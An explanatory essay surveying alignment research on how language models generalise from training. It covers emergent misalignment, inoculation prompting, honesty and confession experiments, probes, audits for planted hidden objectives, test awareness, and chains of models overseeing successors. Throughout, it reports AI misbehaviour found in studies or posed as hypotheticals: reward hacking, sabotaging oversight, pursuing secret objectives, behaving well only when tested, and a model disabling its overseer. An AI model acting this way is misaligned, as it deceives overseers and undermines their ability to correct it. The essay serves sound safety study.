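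Ngo and Christiano argued about which ways of generalising from training are natural, without an account of what makes one natural. Emergent misalignment suggests a partial answer, that models generalise from a behaviour to whatever else the kind of person who behaves that way would do. This is much more orderly than learning an arbitrary goal, and people can recognise the pattern.

The same process can also make a misaligned model more aligned. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all the misalignment. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the misalignment to 0.5%, although the original fault was unrelated to health.

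One of their experiments is harder to interpret. They trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. The model could have adopted a bad character, or it could have inferred that bad answers would be rewarded everywhere. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona", which weakly supports the first explanation.

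### When someone has asked for the flaw

Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The answers contained the same flawed code, but models trained on them did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. So the code alone can't explain the effect. Flawed code suggests malice or carelessness when nobody wanted it, but helpfulness when it was requested for a security class.

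In the earlier formula, a malicious character might be 20 times as likely as a good one to put an unrequested flaw in the code. If the user has asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the ratio falls to about one and the model can learn to write the code without learning which kind of character would write it.

Developers can use this deliberately by permitting or requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompt. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

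Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in a more realistic setting in a 2025 study, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other ways. Telling the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the tests did not include that statement. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

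A single sentence changed what models learned from rewarded hacks, which is hard to explain if reward only strengthens whatever action came before it. The models' understanding of the situation must have affected what they learned. This supports the hope that models can learn what feedback means as well as which outputs score well.

Learning the intention behind feedback also makes mistakes in the feedback more dangerous. Suppose raters reward the crime system for a reassuring report that its own evidence shows is false. A system that learned only from the surface of its reports might just write more like that one. But if it learns to act like the kind of official who would write such a report, it may also become less honest about hospital admissions and patrol costs.

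Permitting a behaviour in the prompt helps only if developers can describe that behaviour. A general statement that hacking is acceptable may cover tricks nobody has noticed. It is harder to see how a prompt could cover a falsehood that the raters believe, because the developers probably believe it too.

A study by Wang and colleagues suggests that the wider damage can be hard to spot. They trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

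### Bad behaviour that returns in familiar settings

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it. They asked models the standard questions, then asked them again with a reminder of the bad training data. For example, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

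| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% when the prompt mentioned a class |

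The remedies helped. Ten thousand good conversations left very little misalignment even with the reminder, and GPT-4o showed hardly any after training on the teaching examples. But a developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have thought all these models were safe.

Permission prompts could also become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. It later gave misaligned answers when a harmless prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, a model learned a Hitler persona under a prompt about adopting an unexpected character. Instructing the model never to adopt an unexpected character could bring the persona back.

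Anthropic may have got better results because its reinforcement learning used answers and reasoning the model had written itself, while most of these experiments used ready-made answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false trivia answers under a permission prompt, the same prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, prompts that were only similar to the permission prompt had no effect. Including reasoning also helped a DeepSeek model. These small experiments trained models to imitate examples, so they don't show how often such triggers survive full reinforcement learning.

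Anthropic's study similarly found that ordinary safety training eliminated its reward-hacking models' misbehaviour in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the models had to act on their own.

Training therefore seems able to select different characters for different settings. This complicates the hopeful reading, because good feedback in one setting may not change bad behaviour in another. A crime system that learned to be candid from conversations with residents might still distort the truth slightly in its weekly report if it had once been rewarded for doing so there.

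### Training a good character on purpose

If bad examples can affect a model's behaviour this broadly, good ones might too. Developers already try to give their models good characters, though Anthropic calls this "more of an art than a science". Anthropic has found patterns of network activity, called persona vectors, that control traits such as flattery and making things up. Training data can strengthen or weaken these patterns, so developers could monitor them for unwanted changes.

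One approach is to change how AIs are portrayed in a model's training data. Many AIs in fiction are villains, and Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model, given the start of a sentence about its secret goal, completed it with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI behaviour to pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved better when the added text described well-behaved AIs and worse when it described badly behaved ones. The effect lasted through post-training, which is encouraging, but the study measured behaviour with tests that people know how to score.

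Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, serves a similar purpose. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a kind of character that hardly exists in human writing. For example, a good AI assistant might need to be comfortable with being switched off or with working alongside many copies of itself.

The persona account also gives a reason to teach judgement instead of narrow rules. Suppose developers train the crime system to refer every safety question to the police, even when a resident only wants to know which of two streets is better lit. A person who answered like that would probably care more about avoiding blame than about helping, and the system might learn that trait along with the rule. In a similar example from Marks and colleagues, training a model to say that it doesn't know its confidential instructions may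 make it more willing to lie, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not.

Rules do have the advantage that an evaluator can easily check whether a model followed them. Good judgement is harder to check, because an evaluator who reads a thoughtful explanation for an unusual decision may not be able to tell whether the explanation is the real reason.

Developers could also train on a wider range of decisions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five prongs may recognise one with four, but is less likely to recognise a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. The post argues that training a model as a chatbot and hoping it will run the world well is more like the second case. It proposes adding invented high-stakes decisions to the training data,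 such as how to respond to a user who argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control.

The same post describes how this could backfire. Suppose developers reward a model for ruthless power-seeking during most of its training, then add some examples in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that it had been wrong about its goals. The post doesn't test this, but the danger is plausible because developers train commercial models for several aims at once, including solving hard problems and keeping users engaged.

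### Whether the character is in charge

Even a thoroughly good Assistant would be less reassuring if something else in the network controlled when it was used. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a network that only simulates characters and has no aims of its own to an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons nobody understands.

An intermediate possibility is more relevant to Christiano's argument. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever character is holding the user's attention, even if none of its characters wants to hold it. A network could similarly pursue high ratings by choosing between sincere characters, perhaps using a candid analyst when the rater can check the figures and an optimist when she can't. Each character would believe what it said, but the overall policy would still be to please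 the rater.

Marks and colleagues report an odd result that might point to something beyond the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask a harmless probability question if it landed heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They asked the model to continue the user's message, not to reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle which account is right.

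Marks and colleagues expect models to stay close to familiar characters for two reasons. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that already exist, and networks probably tend to reuse what they have, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The first reason may weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but the late versions of o3 that closely followed their grader suggest that enough reinforcement learning can teach something other than a pleasant character.

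### Questions that no human can answer

The hardest problem for the view that models learn the intention behind feedback is that human writing contains no honest answers to questions no human could answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A model can do well on all their tests by imitating human judgement, so methods that work on those tests may fail once a model knows things that people don't.

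Human writing contains many honest answers to questions that the listener couldn't have answered. For example, a doctor tells a patient what a scan shows, and a mechanic tells a driver why the brakes failed. A model could learn from these examples that honest speakers say what they know even when nobody present can check it. The hopeful reading is right only if the model extends this lesson to its own knowledge.

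But a person knew the answer in each of those examples. A model could fit human writing equally well by learning to report the information in its own network or by learning to say what an honest, well-informed person would believe. The second may be easier to learn, because it avoids the translation step that Christiano's honest model needs.

Marks and colleagues distinguish between a character and the author who writes the character. An author may know that water boils at 100°C and still write a character who sincerely believes it boils at 50°C. Training can make the character more honest without changing how much of the author's knowledge the character has. Developers could train models on stories about AIs that tell people things no human knows, but the people writing those stories wouldn't know those things either. They could describe the trait but couldn't give a real example of it.

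In the earlier example, the crime system's best estimate was 400 unreported burglaries, while the investigators would have found 150 most believable. If training had given the system the character of an honest investigator, it might sincerely answer 150 as that character.

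## How good generalisation could be recognised where nobody can check

If the crime system answers 150 when its own best estimate is 400, the investigators can't tell, because they don't know the true figure. Developers also can't try several training methods and keep the one with the best results, because the bad kinds of generalisation would look good too, as Christiano pointed out in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*.

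His claim is about comparing results on the questions that matter, so it does not rule out indirect tests, in which researchers know the answer but keep it out of training.

### An experiment with a withheld answer

Christiano proposed a test of this kind in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It uses a language model trained on a lot of English and French but few translations. Predicting French text requires understanding a good deal of French. Developers want the model to answer questions in English about French sentences. They sort the questions into grammar, definitions and tone, and pretend they can check grammar with a textbook and definitions with a dictionary, but can't check tone at all.

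The developers train the model to answer accurately in the two categories they can check, then ask it about tone, and bilingual speakers mark its answers. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so it may have the relevant knowledge even when it answers wrongly. The experiment tests whether training the model to report what it knows in the first two categories also leads it to report what it knows about tone. Some categories are harder than others, so Christiano recommended comparing two models on the same questions, one trained with the answers about tone and one without.

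He guessed that this simple version would fail. When asked whether an author is angry or sad, the model might reply that "en colère" means "angry", because nobody has taught it what sort of answer people want. He therefore added a plausibility test. Raters who know no French can penalise that reply for missing the question, and can accept "the word *fin* suggests the author is sad" as the right sort of reply, even without knowing whether it is true. They can also ask about the same phrase in several sentences and penalise contradictions.

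As the checks get stricter, fewer models pass them. Christiano expected those that still pass to either tell the truth or bluff very well. Training has already forced the model to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, so he thought telling the truth about tone might be the easiest thing left for it to learn. But a model could also pass by being honest about obvious anger and bluffing about irony, and there are many such mixtures.

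Christiano thought the real problem might have the same structure, with a few kinds of question that get steadily harder to check. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of question | Example for the crime system | What training can require |
|---|---|---|
| People can answer it quickly | Did reported burglaries fall last week? | A plausible, accurate answer |
| People can answer it with careful thought | Did reports fall further in districts with extra patrols? | A plausible, accurate answer |
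| Careful people make mistakes, but a very thorough analysis can catch them | Did the patrols cause the fall? | A plausible, accurate answer |
| People never get it right | Which policy would leave the city safest in 100 years? | A plausible answer |

The model uses the relevant information for its other tasks in all four cases. Nobody knows whether learning everything else also makes the model accurate on the last kind of question.

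Networks usually generalise best from thousands of varied examples, but there are only a few jumps to a truly new kind of question. The grid has two that developers can test before the one that matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If honesty carried over both times, the rule would give it a 75% chance of carrying over again. But the rule assumes that the third jump is like the first two, which is the point in dispute.

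Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result in the translation experiment at "maybe ~50%". He thought a failure would probably have a mundane cause, because he did not expect models like GPT-3 to have learned to tell people what they want to hear. If models did generalise well, he would conclude that the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism. He wanted a method meant to work for models of any capability to produce answers that reflect everything the model knows, which is a much higher standard than answering better than an untrained model.

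His biggest worry was that the test is too easy. Human writing contains plenty of honest explanations of French and very little convincing nonsense about it, so a model might give honest answers just because they resemble its training text. He suggested repeating the experiment with a model that plays a computer game such as StarCraft well but was never trained on text about it. The model would have no human explanations of the game to copy.

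### Confessions that training did not cover

In the closest test so far, *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to confess when it had answered falsely. The training data used 385 factual questions at high-school level, each appearing twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true and the model replied honestly. None of the 770 examples mentioned hidden aims.

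The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, which they instructed it to keep secret. In one, it had to organise a day trip and share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards they asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 denied having a secret objective every time. The trained model nearly always confessed, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no secret. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets caught with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1. Further questions brought out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks. The trained model still pursued its secret objectives, and it admitted less when asked whether it had done anything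 harmful.

This is good evidence that honesty can carry over to a very different setting. The questioner acted as if they had not seen the secret instructions, so a model that said whatever the questioner would believe could have kept denying them. But the instructions were written in the model's prompt, so the model might have learned to say what a reader of the full transcript would call true. That rule gives the right answer about secret instructions, but it doesn't help with the 400 unreported burglaries, which no transcript mentions.

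*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a separate "honest persona" to review and report on what the main model has written. In manual tests outside its training, the persona reliably pointed out political bias in the answers of a model known for it. It also reported misconduct from any part of a long conversation. People could see the political bias for themselves, so it is another held-out category they can check.

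A positive result also needs a control. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports attempts to make models more honest by training them on several sets of honest answers. For comparison, the researchers trained on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and replies not designed to teach honesty. It also produced high honesty scores, and the researchers suggest that ordinary chat training may itself encourage honesty. Without this comparison, a developer could credit a special honesty method with an effect that most ordinary chat data would also have had.

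### Experts who know the answer

Sandwiching applies the same idea to supervision. Researchers pick a task that specialists do well but that neither the model nor ordinary people can do well alone. Ordinary people then supervise the model without the specialists' help, and researchers use the specialists' answers to check how well they did. The ordinary people stand in for humanity supervising a system that knows more than people do.

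Sam Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone.

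The participants must therefore have recognised some of the assistant's mistakes, which is encouraging. But this assistant made mistakes because it was unreliable. One that aimed to satisfy the participants would make mistakes they were unlikely to notice, like the models that learned to write convincing wrong answers. Researchers could repeat the experiment with that kind of assistant, and the specialists would still expose its mistakes, but there are no specialists who could do this for the underlying goal.

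### Measurements that all agree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, published in 2023 by Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, provides practice cases for the diamond problem. It contains four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. The measurements can all be positive either because it did happen or because something interfered with them. A detection method has to tell these cases apart, using a model that predicts the measurements well.

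Having several measurements helps because a model needs different reasons to predict that they will agree when they are all right and when they are all wrong. Suppose three sensors check whether a diamond is in a vault, and each fails independently 5% of the time. If the diamond is missing, all three will show it by accident only once in 8,000 cases. A model that confidently predicts three positive readings for an empty vault must be relying on something else, such as a thief's plan to feed false data to all of them. Researchers can look inside the model for this difference in reasons even if they can't follow the plan.

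The methods Roger and colleagues tried beat simple ones on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers could measure the shortfall because they had built the cases and knew which ones involved tampering. A developer who applied the same methods to the crime system would get a list of suspicious reports but couldn't measure how accurate it was.

### Labels from the model itself

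If people's labels teach models to please people, developers could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training examples. The method searches for a set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the $I$ term, the method could get a high score by labelling everything "true". It looks for very simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled correct.

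The search typically starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. The program picks another example, asks the model which label best fits the existing ones, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. Early on, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, so that it doesn't get stuck after a bad start.

On maths solutions and questions about common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. In another test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% right. The method got 80%, the same as training on correct labels, so it had drawn out an ability that the human labellers lacked.

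The researchers also used the method on 5,000 pairs of answers to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which is an ordinary stand-in for human preferences, so they can't show whether the assistant was more honest.

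The method looks for the concept that lets the model best predict the examples' labels from one another without contradiction. Wen and colleagues showed this with a deliberately impossible task, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of what the model has learned about good poems. Even a concept that is salient to the model may be the wrong one. Labels that follow the beliefs of well-informed people would be as predictable from one another, and as consistent, as labels that follow the truth.

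The result on common misconceptions counts slightly against that worry, because the method didn't settle on the popular mistake. But the test can't distinguish the truth from expert opinion, because experts already knew the correct answers.

### Reading the truth inside a network

Other methods ignore what a model says and use a probe to look for a direction in its internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Collin Burns, who later led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, and colleagues introduced a way to find one without labels in 2022. It shows the network each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and turns the activity into two probabilities. The probe learns by making this quantity small:

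$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term penalises contradictions, since a claim and its denial can't both be true. The second penalises giving both a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 for the claim and 0.1 for its denial give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Truth has the pattern this formula rewards, but so do many other properties. If the investigators believe that burglaries fell, "the investigators believe this" is true of the claim and false of its denial. A probe that found the investigators' beliefs would have just as low a loss as one that found the model's. So the formula alone isn't enough to distinguish an honest report from the human simulator's.

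How much this matters depends on which concept stands out most in the network. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from easy labelled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what they learned about truth would carry over to harder questions.

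In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The model apparently represents who agrees with whom more prominently than grammar, so a method meant to detect truth could detect agreement instead.

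The result was starker for political statements. Nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, even though the prompt was about whether they were factually correct. The only exception was a method that combined many probes.

The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the examples were safe, as they would be for a developer looking for rare misconduct. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on the easy questions scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

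A detector should also indicate when its judgement is unreliable. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but all of them assigned about the same confidence to the opinions. A developer would get no warning that the questions no longer had correct answers.

These tests left out some methods, including those that retrain the whole model, and combining methods helped a little. The larger difficulty is what Canavan and colleagues call silent failure. Because they had labels for both political leaning and correctness, they could tell that a probe had found political leaning. People would most want to use such a probe where they have neither kind of label, and it would return confident answers there whether or not it had found the truth.

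### Looking for an aim that researchers planted

A developer can also test the investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an aim very close to the one that worries Christiano. They taught it about the mistakes reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. The model then did other things it believed reward models would rate highly, including some that its training had never rewarded.

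Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about its aim or its training. Three of them found the aim. They searched the training data, looked for telling patterns in the network's activity and tried to provoke the model into revealing its aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

This shows that the aim of pleasing a reward model can leave traces that people can find, even when the model's ordinary answers look fine. Suppose that auditors find such an aim 75% of the time when it exists, and never report one that doesn't. If a developer thinks the chance that a model has such an aim is 50%, an audit that finds nothing should lower it to 20%:

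$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.2$$

That is much stronger evidence than a careful evaluation gives if models with either motive pass it equally often. But three out of four is a very rough estimate of the detection rate, and the calculation assumes that an aim that arises by accident is as easy to find as a planted one. The planted aim came with written material about reward models that the teams could search for, whereas an aim that grew out of millions of ordinary ratings would have no such material.

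Li and colleagues hoped that confession training would help with this kind of audit. But their models were given their secret aims in a prompt, and a model might pursue an aim it acquired in training without being able to describe it. The natural next experiment is to train a model to admit factual errors, then train a secret aim into it and test whether it confesses that aim.

### Models that recognise a test

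All these experiments rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models take fewer covert actions.

OpenAI's 2026 study of metagaming used a broader measure and found the behaviour in more than half of runs on two tests, even after safety training. Such rates depend on the test, and almost any capable model will identify an obviously artificial scenario as a possible test.

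If a model detects that it is being tested, experiments on whether it will misbehave are affected most, because a model that has learned to please its testers will behave well while they are watching. Experiments that look for knowledge are affected less, because a probe reads the network whether or not the model detects the test. In Christiano's translation experiment, a model that detected the test might predict that bilingual speakers would mark its answers about tone. If it had learned to please people, it would then answer truthfully, and researchers would mistake this for good generalisation.

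Researchers could make tests more realistic or compare runs in which the model seems suspicious with runs in which it doesn't. They could also change what the model believes about its audience, as the experiment with invented documents did for o3. If a model gives the same answer about tone whether or not it believes its judges know French, it is probably not tailoring the answer to them. This is a stronger test than marking the answer, but it wouldn't show what the model does with a question that it knows nobody can mark.

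### Safe inputs and dangerous ones

In a 2025 essay on giving AI systems safe motives, Carlsmith separates two problems. The first is finding out whether a model follows instructions on safe inputs, meaning situations where a failure would do limited harm. The second, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", is knowing whether to expect the same behaviour on dangerous inputs, where the model could cause a catastrophe and people are relying on it not to. Developers can't test a model on dangerous inputs directly, because a failure might leave nobody able to run another test.

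For the crime system, a simulated city is a safe input that can be run a million times. Control of every real police officer's orders, with no human able to override them, is a dangerous input, and the system would be handed that control only once.

People sometimes trust others without a direct test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. He bases this on a long record of ordinary behaviour and a good understanding of what people are like. Carlsmith thinks developers could build a similar understanding of AI systems much faster, by testing a model on an enormous variety of safe inputs and recording how its behaviour changes after each change in training. They would aim for a theory that correctly predicts what happens in cases nobody has tried yet. Cotra asked for something similar, a record of successful predictions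 about how models generalise.

His plan splits the problem into four steps. First, developers use accurate evaluations to get the model to follow instructions on safe inputs. Second, they make sure it isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them about what it will do later. Third, they study what else might change when the model is given dangerous inputs. Last, they make sure the instructions rule out going rogue, which he expects to be comparatively easy.

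The stages tolerate different amounts of error. If developers accidentally reward some cheating, the model may learn to cheat without becoming willing to kill, though Carlsmith says it is an open question which flaws in feedback lead to which dangers. Developers have much less room for error if a model is deliberately hiding its plans. Once they have ruled that out, the third stage becomes ordinary science, because nothing is trying to hide the answer from them. They can study similar changes among safe inputs, such as giving a model more authority in one simulation than in another.

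Christiano's problem lies mostly in the first stage. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who want a model to be honest but can't tell whether it is, even on safe inputs. He is quite worried that developers might rapidly lose the ability to evaluate models without noticing, and so go on rewarding bad behaviour. The system that closed the youth clubs did its harm on safe inputs, through a long series of ordinary decisions that each looked acceptable to the people who checked them.

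### Testing a method before it matters

By the end of 2022, Christiano sounded more hopeful about getting useful feedback on alignment research. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance and test remedies for it, with results that should carry over to an AI takeover. He was less sure about models that behave well only to gain power later, but if that turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study it in the same way.

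This is compatible with his 2021 claim that nobody can judge a method by whether its final product is good. In 2022 he pointed out that most plausible methods depend on something more specific, which people can check. If a method requires researchers to understand part of a network, they can test whether they understand that part of today's networks. If it requires that a model can't tell a test from real use, they can measure how often it can. People can also see now that a probe has failed if it follows the agreeable character in the prompt, years before anyone needs to rely on a probe.

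He therefore recommended looking for methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. Tests that rely on a model not knowing it is being tested do not meet this standard, because more capable models are better at recognising tests. Training a model to confess its errors might meet it, depending on whether the model learns to report what it believes or what a well-informed reader would accept.

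Laboratory work could also show generalisation failing. Christiano imagined an AI that tries to cheat, gets corrected by its overseer and learns to behave. A more capable version behaves equally well until it is able to disable the overseer, and then does so without having tried and failed before. This demonstration would prove that an AI with a good record can suddenly start to misbehave, and he expected it to persuade the large AI companies to slow down. He also accepted that a model might hide its aims in the real world even if nothing similar had appeared in the laboratory.

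## Generalising in short steps with help from earlier models

The more a model's real use differs from a test, the less developers can learn about that use from the test. They could keep the difference small by making each model only slightly more capable than the last. In the 2021 thread, Christiano described a series of "short hops", in which a helpful model stays helpful as it becomes moderately smarter, then carries out the next step of training on people's behalf.

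He agreed with researchers at MIRI that helpfulness is unlikely to survive an unlimited increase in ability without becoming distorted, but he was more optimistic than they were that it would generalise across small increases.

Suppose the city trusts version 1 of its crime system. Version 2 will be slightly better at everything, including hiding things. Version 1 reads version 2's plans, searches its records and scores its answers during training. If version 2 proves trustworthy, it does the same for version 3. Eventually, version 9 can check version 10's plans even though the residents can't.

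### Breeding for friendliness

People who doubt that training can produce good motives often point to evolution, which selected humans for having surviving offspring but produced a species that uses contraception. Christiano finds this comparison weak because nothing in evolution guarded against bad generalisation. Developers, by contrast, can deliberately train a model on cases where the intended goal and other goals lead to different behaviour.

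He prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely stay that way across today's range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme in each generation, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond that range.

Under that arrangement, the breeders are never much less capable than the people they are selecting. Christiano thinks MIRI tends to assume a huge capability gap between the overseer and the system in training. He considers this unreasonable because developers will have a system that is nearly as smart before they have the smarter one.

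One objection is that breeders start with an animal whose traits they know and which varies fairly predictably, while developers do not. A reply is that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which is how language models learned to write fluent English, and nobody could breed a dog to do that. Developers do have finer control over behaviour in the examples, but breeders have better reason to expect untested animals to resemble the tested ones. The comparison is also weaker if the animals being bred are humans rather than dogs, because a person who understood the breeding programme could pretend to be friendly.

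### Whether small steps can cross a difference of kind

Short steps narrow the gap in ability between the judge and the system it judges, which makes the judge harder to fool. If version 1 is honest and nearly as capable as version 2, then version 2 will struggle to get a good rating from version 1 without actually doing well. With an honest judge at every step, the difference between looking good and being good could therefore be reduced to a series of small differences in ability.

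But suppose version 1 has learned to report whatever the city's investigators will believe. Version 2 puts the number of unreported burglaries at 150, the figure the investigators find most believable, and they ask version 1 whether that is right. Version 1's own best estimate is 400, but it approves the report. Every later step could go as planned and still pass on the same flaw, because short steps preserve the motive the chain starts with, whether good or bad.

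*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem with using AI assistants to check new systems. Developers would argue that each new system is safe because the assistant that helped them check it was itself safe, but they don't yet know how to build the first safe assistant.

Still, the first case is easier than the whole problem. Version 1 has to be honest only about questions slightly beyond what its judges can check, and researchers can test it on held-out questions while its mistakes do limited harm. The proposal still requires a model to generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't, but this happens at the start of the chain, where tests are most reliable.

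Small changes can also accumulate. If each version gives 5% more weight to safety over privacy than the last, version 11 gives it 63% more than version 1 did, since $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$. Each version might approve its successor's priorities, even though the residents who approved version 1 would be appalled by version 11. Developers could also have version 1 check every later version, but this would work only while version 1 could understand their plans.

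### How errors add up

Suppose the chain has ten hops, and each has an independent 95% chance of producing a trustworthy model. All ten succeed with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If each of ten hops has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. Making the hops smaller doesn't necessarily help, because the chain then needs more of them. Twenty hops at 97.5% each have about a 60% chance of all succeeding, the same as ten hops at 95%. Smaller hops improve the odds only if halving a hop cuts its chance of failure by more than half.

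The hops may not be independent. If there is a 5% chance that the training method has a flaw that ruins every hop, and otherwise every hop works, the whole chain has a 95% chance of succeeding. Shared causes of failure can therefore make a chain more reliable than multiplying the success rates of each hop would suggest. They also make failures harder to catch, because a model is unlikely to detect a flaw in its successor that it shares.

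Suppose each model detects 80% of failed hops and never rejects a good one, and developers repeat a hop until the result passes. The chance that a model that passes is trustworthy is then

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2} \approx 0.99$$

and the ten-hop chain succeeds about 90% of the time. If each model shares most of its successor's blind spots and detects only 20% of failures, the figure is about 66%.

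This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 95% chance of success. If the training method always produces the same fault, developers who keep trying will eventually get a faulty model that passes. They would do better to find out why the first attempt failed.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a chain in which each model helps people research the safety of the next. They give several reasons to expect the models to share errors. The models may have the same weights, training data and training process, and training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

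Their example is a set of ten research papers, each providing evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, but all relying on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. If people start out thinking the model is 50% likely to be safe, and each paper independently doubles the odds that it is, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher.

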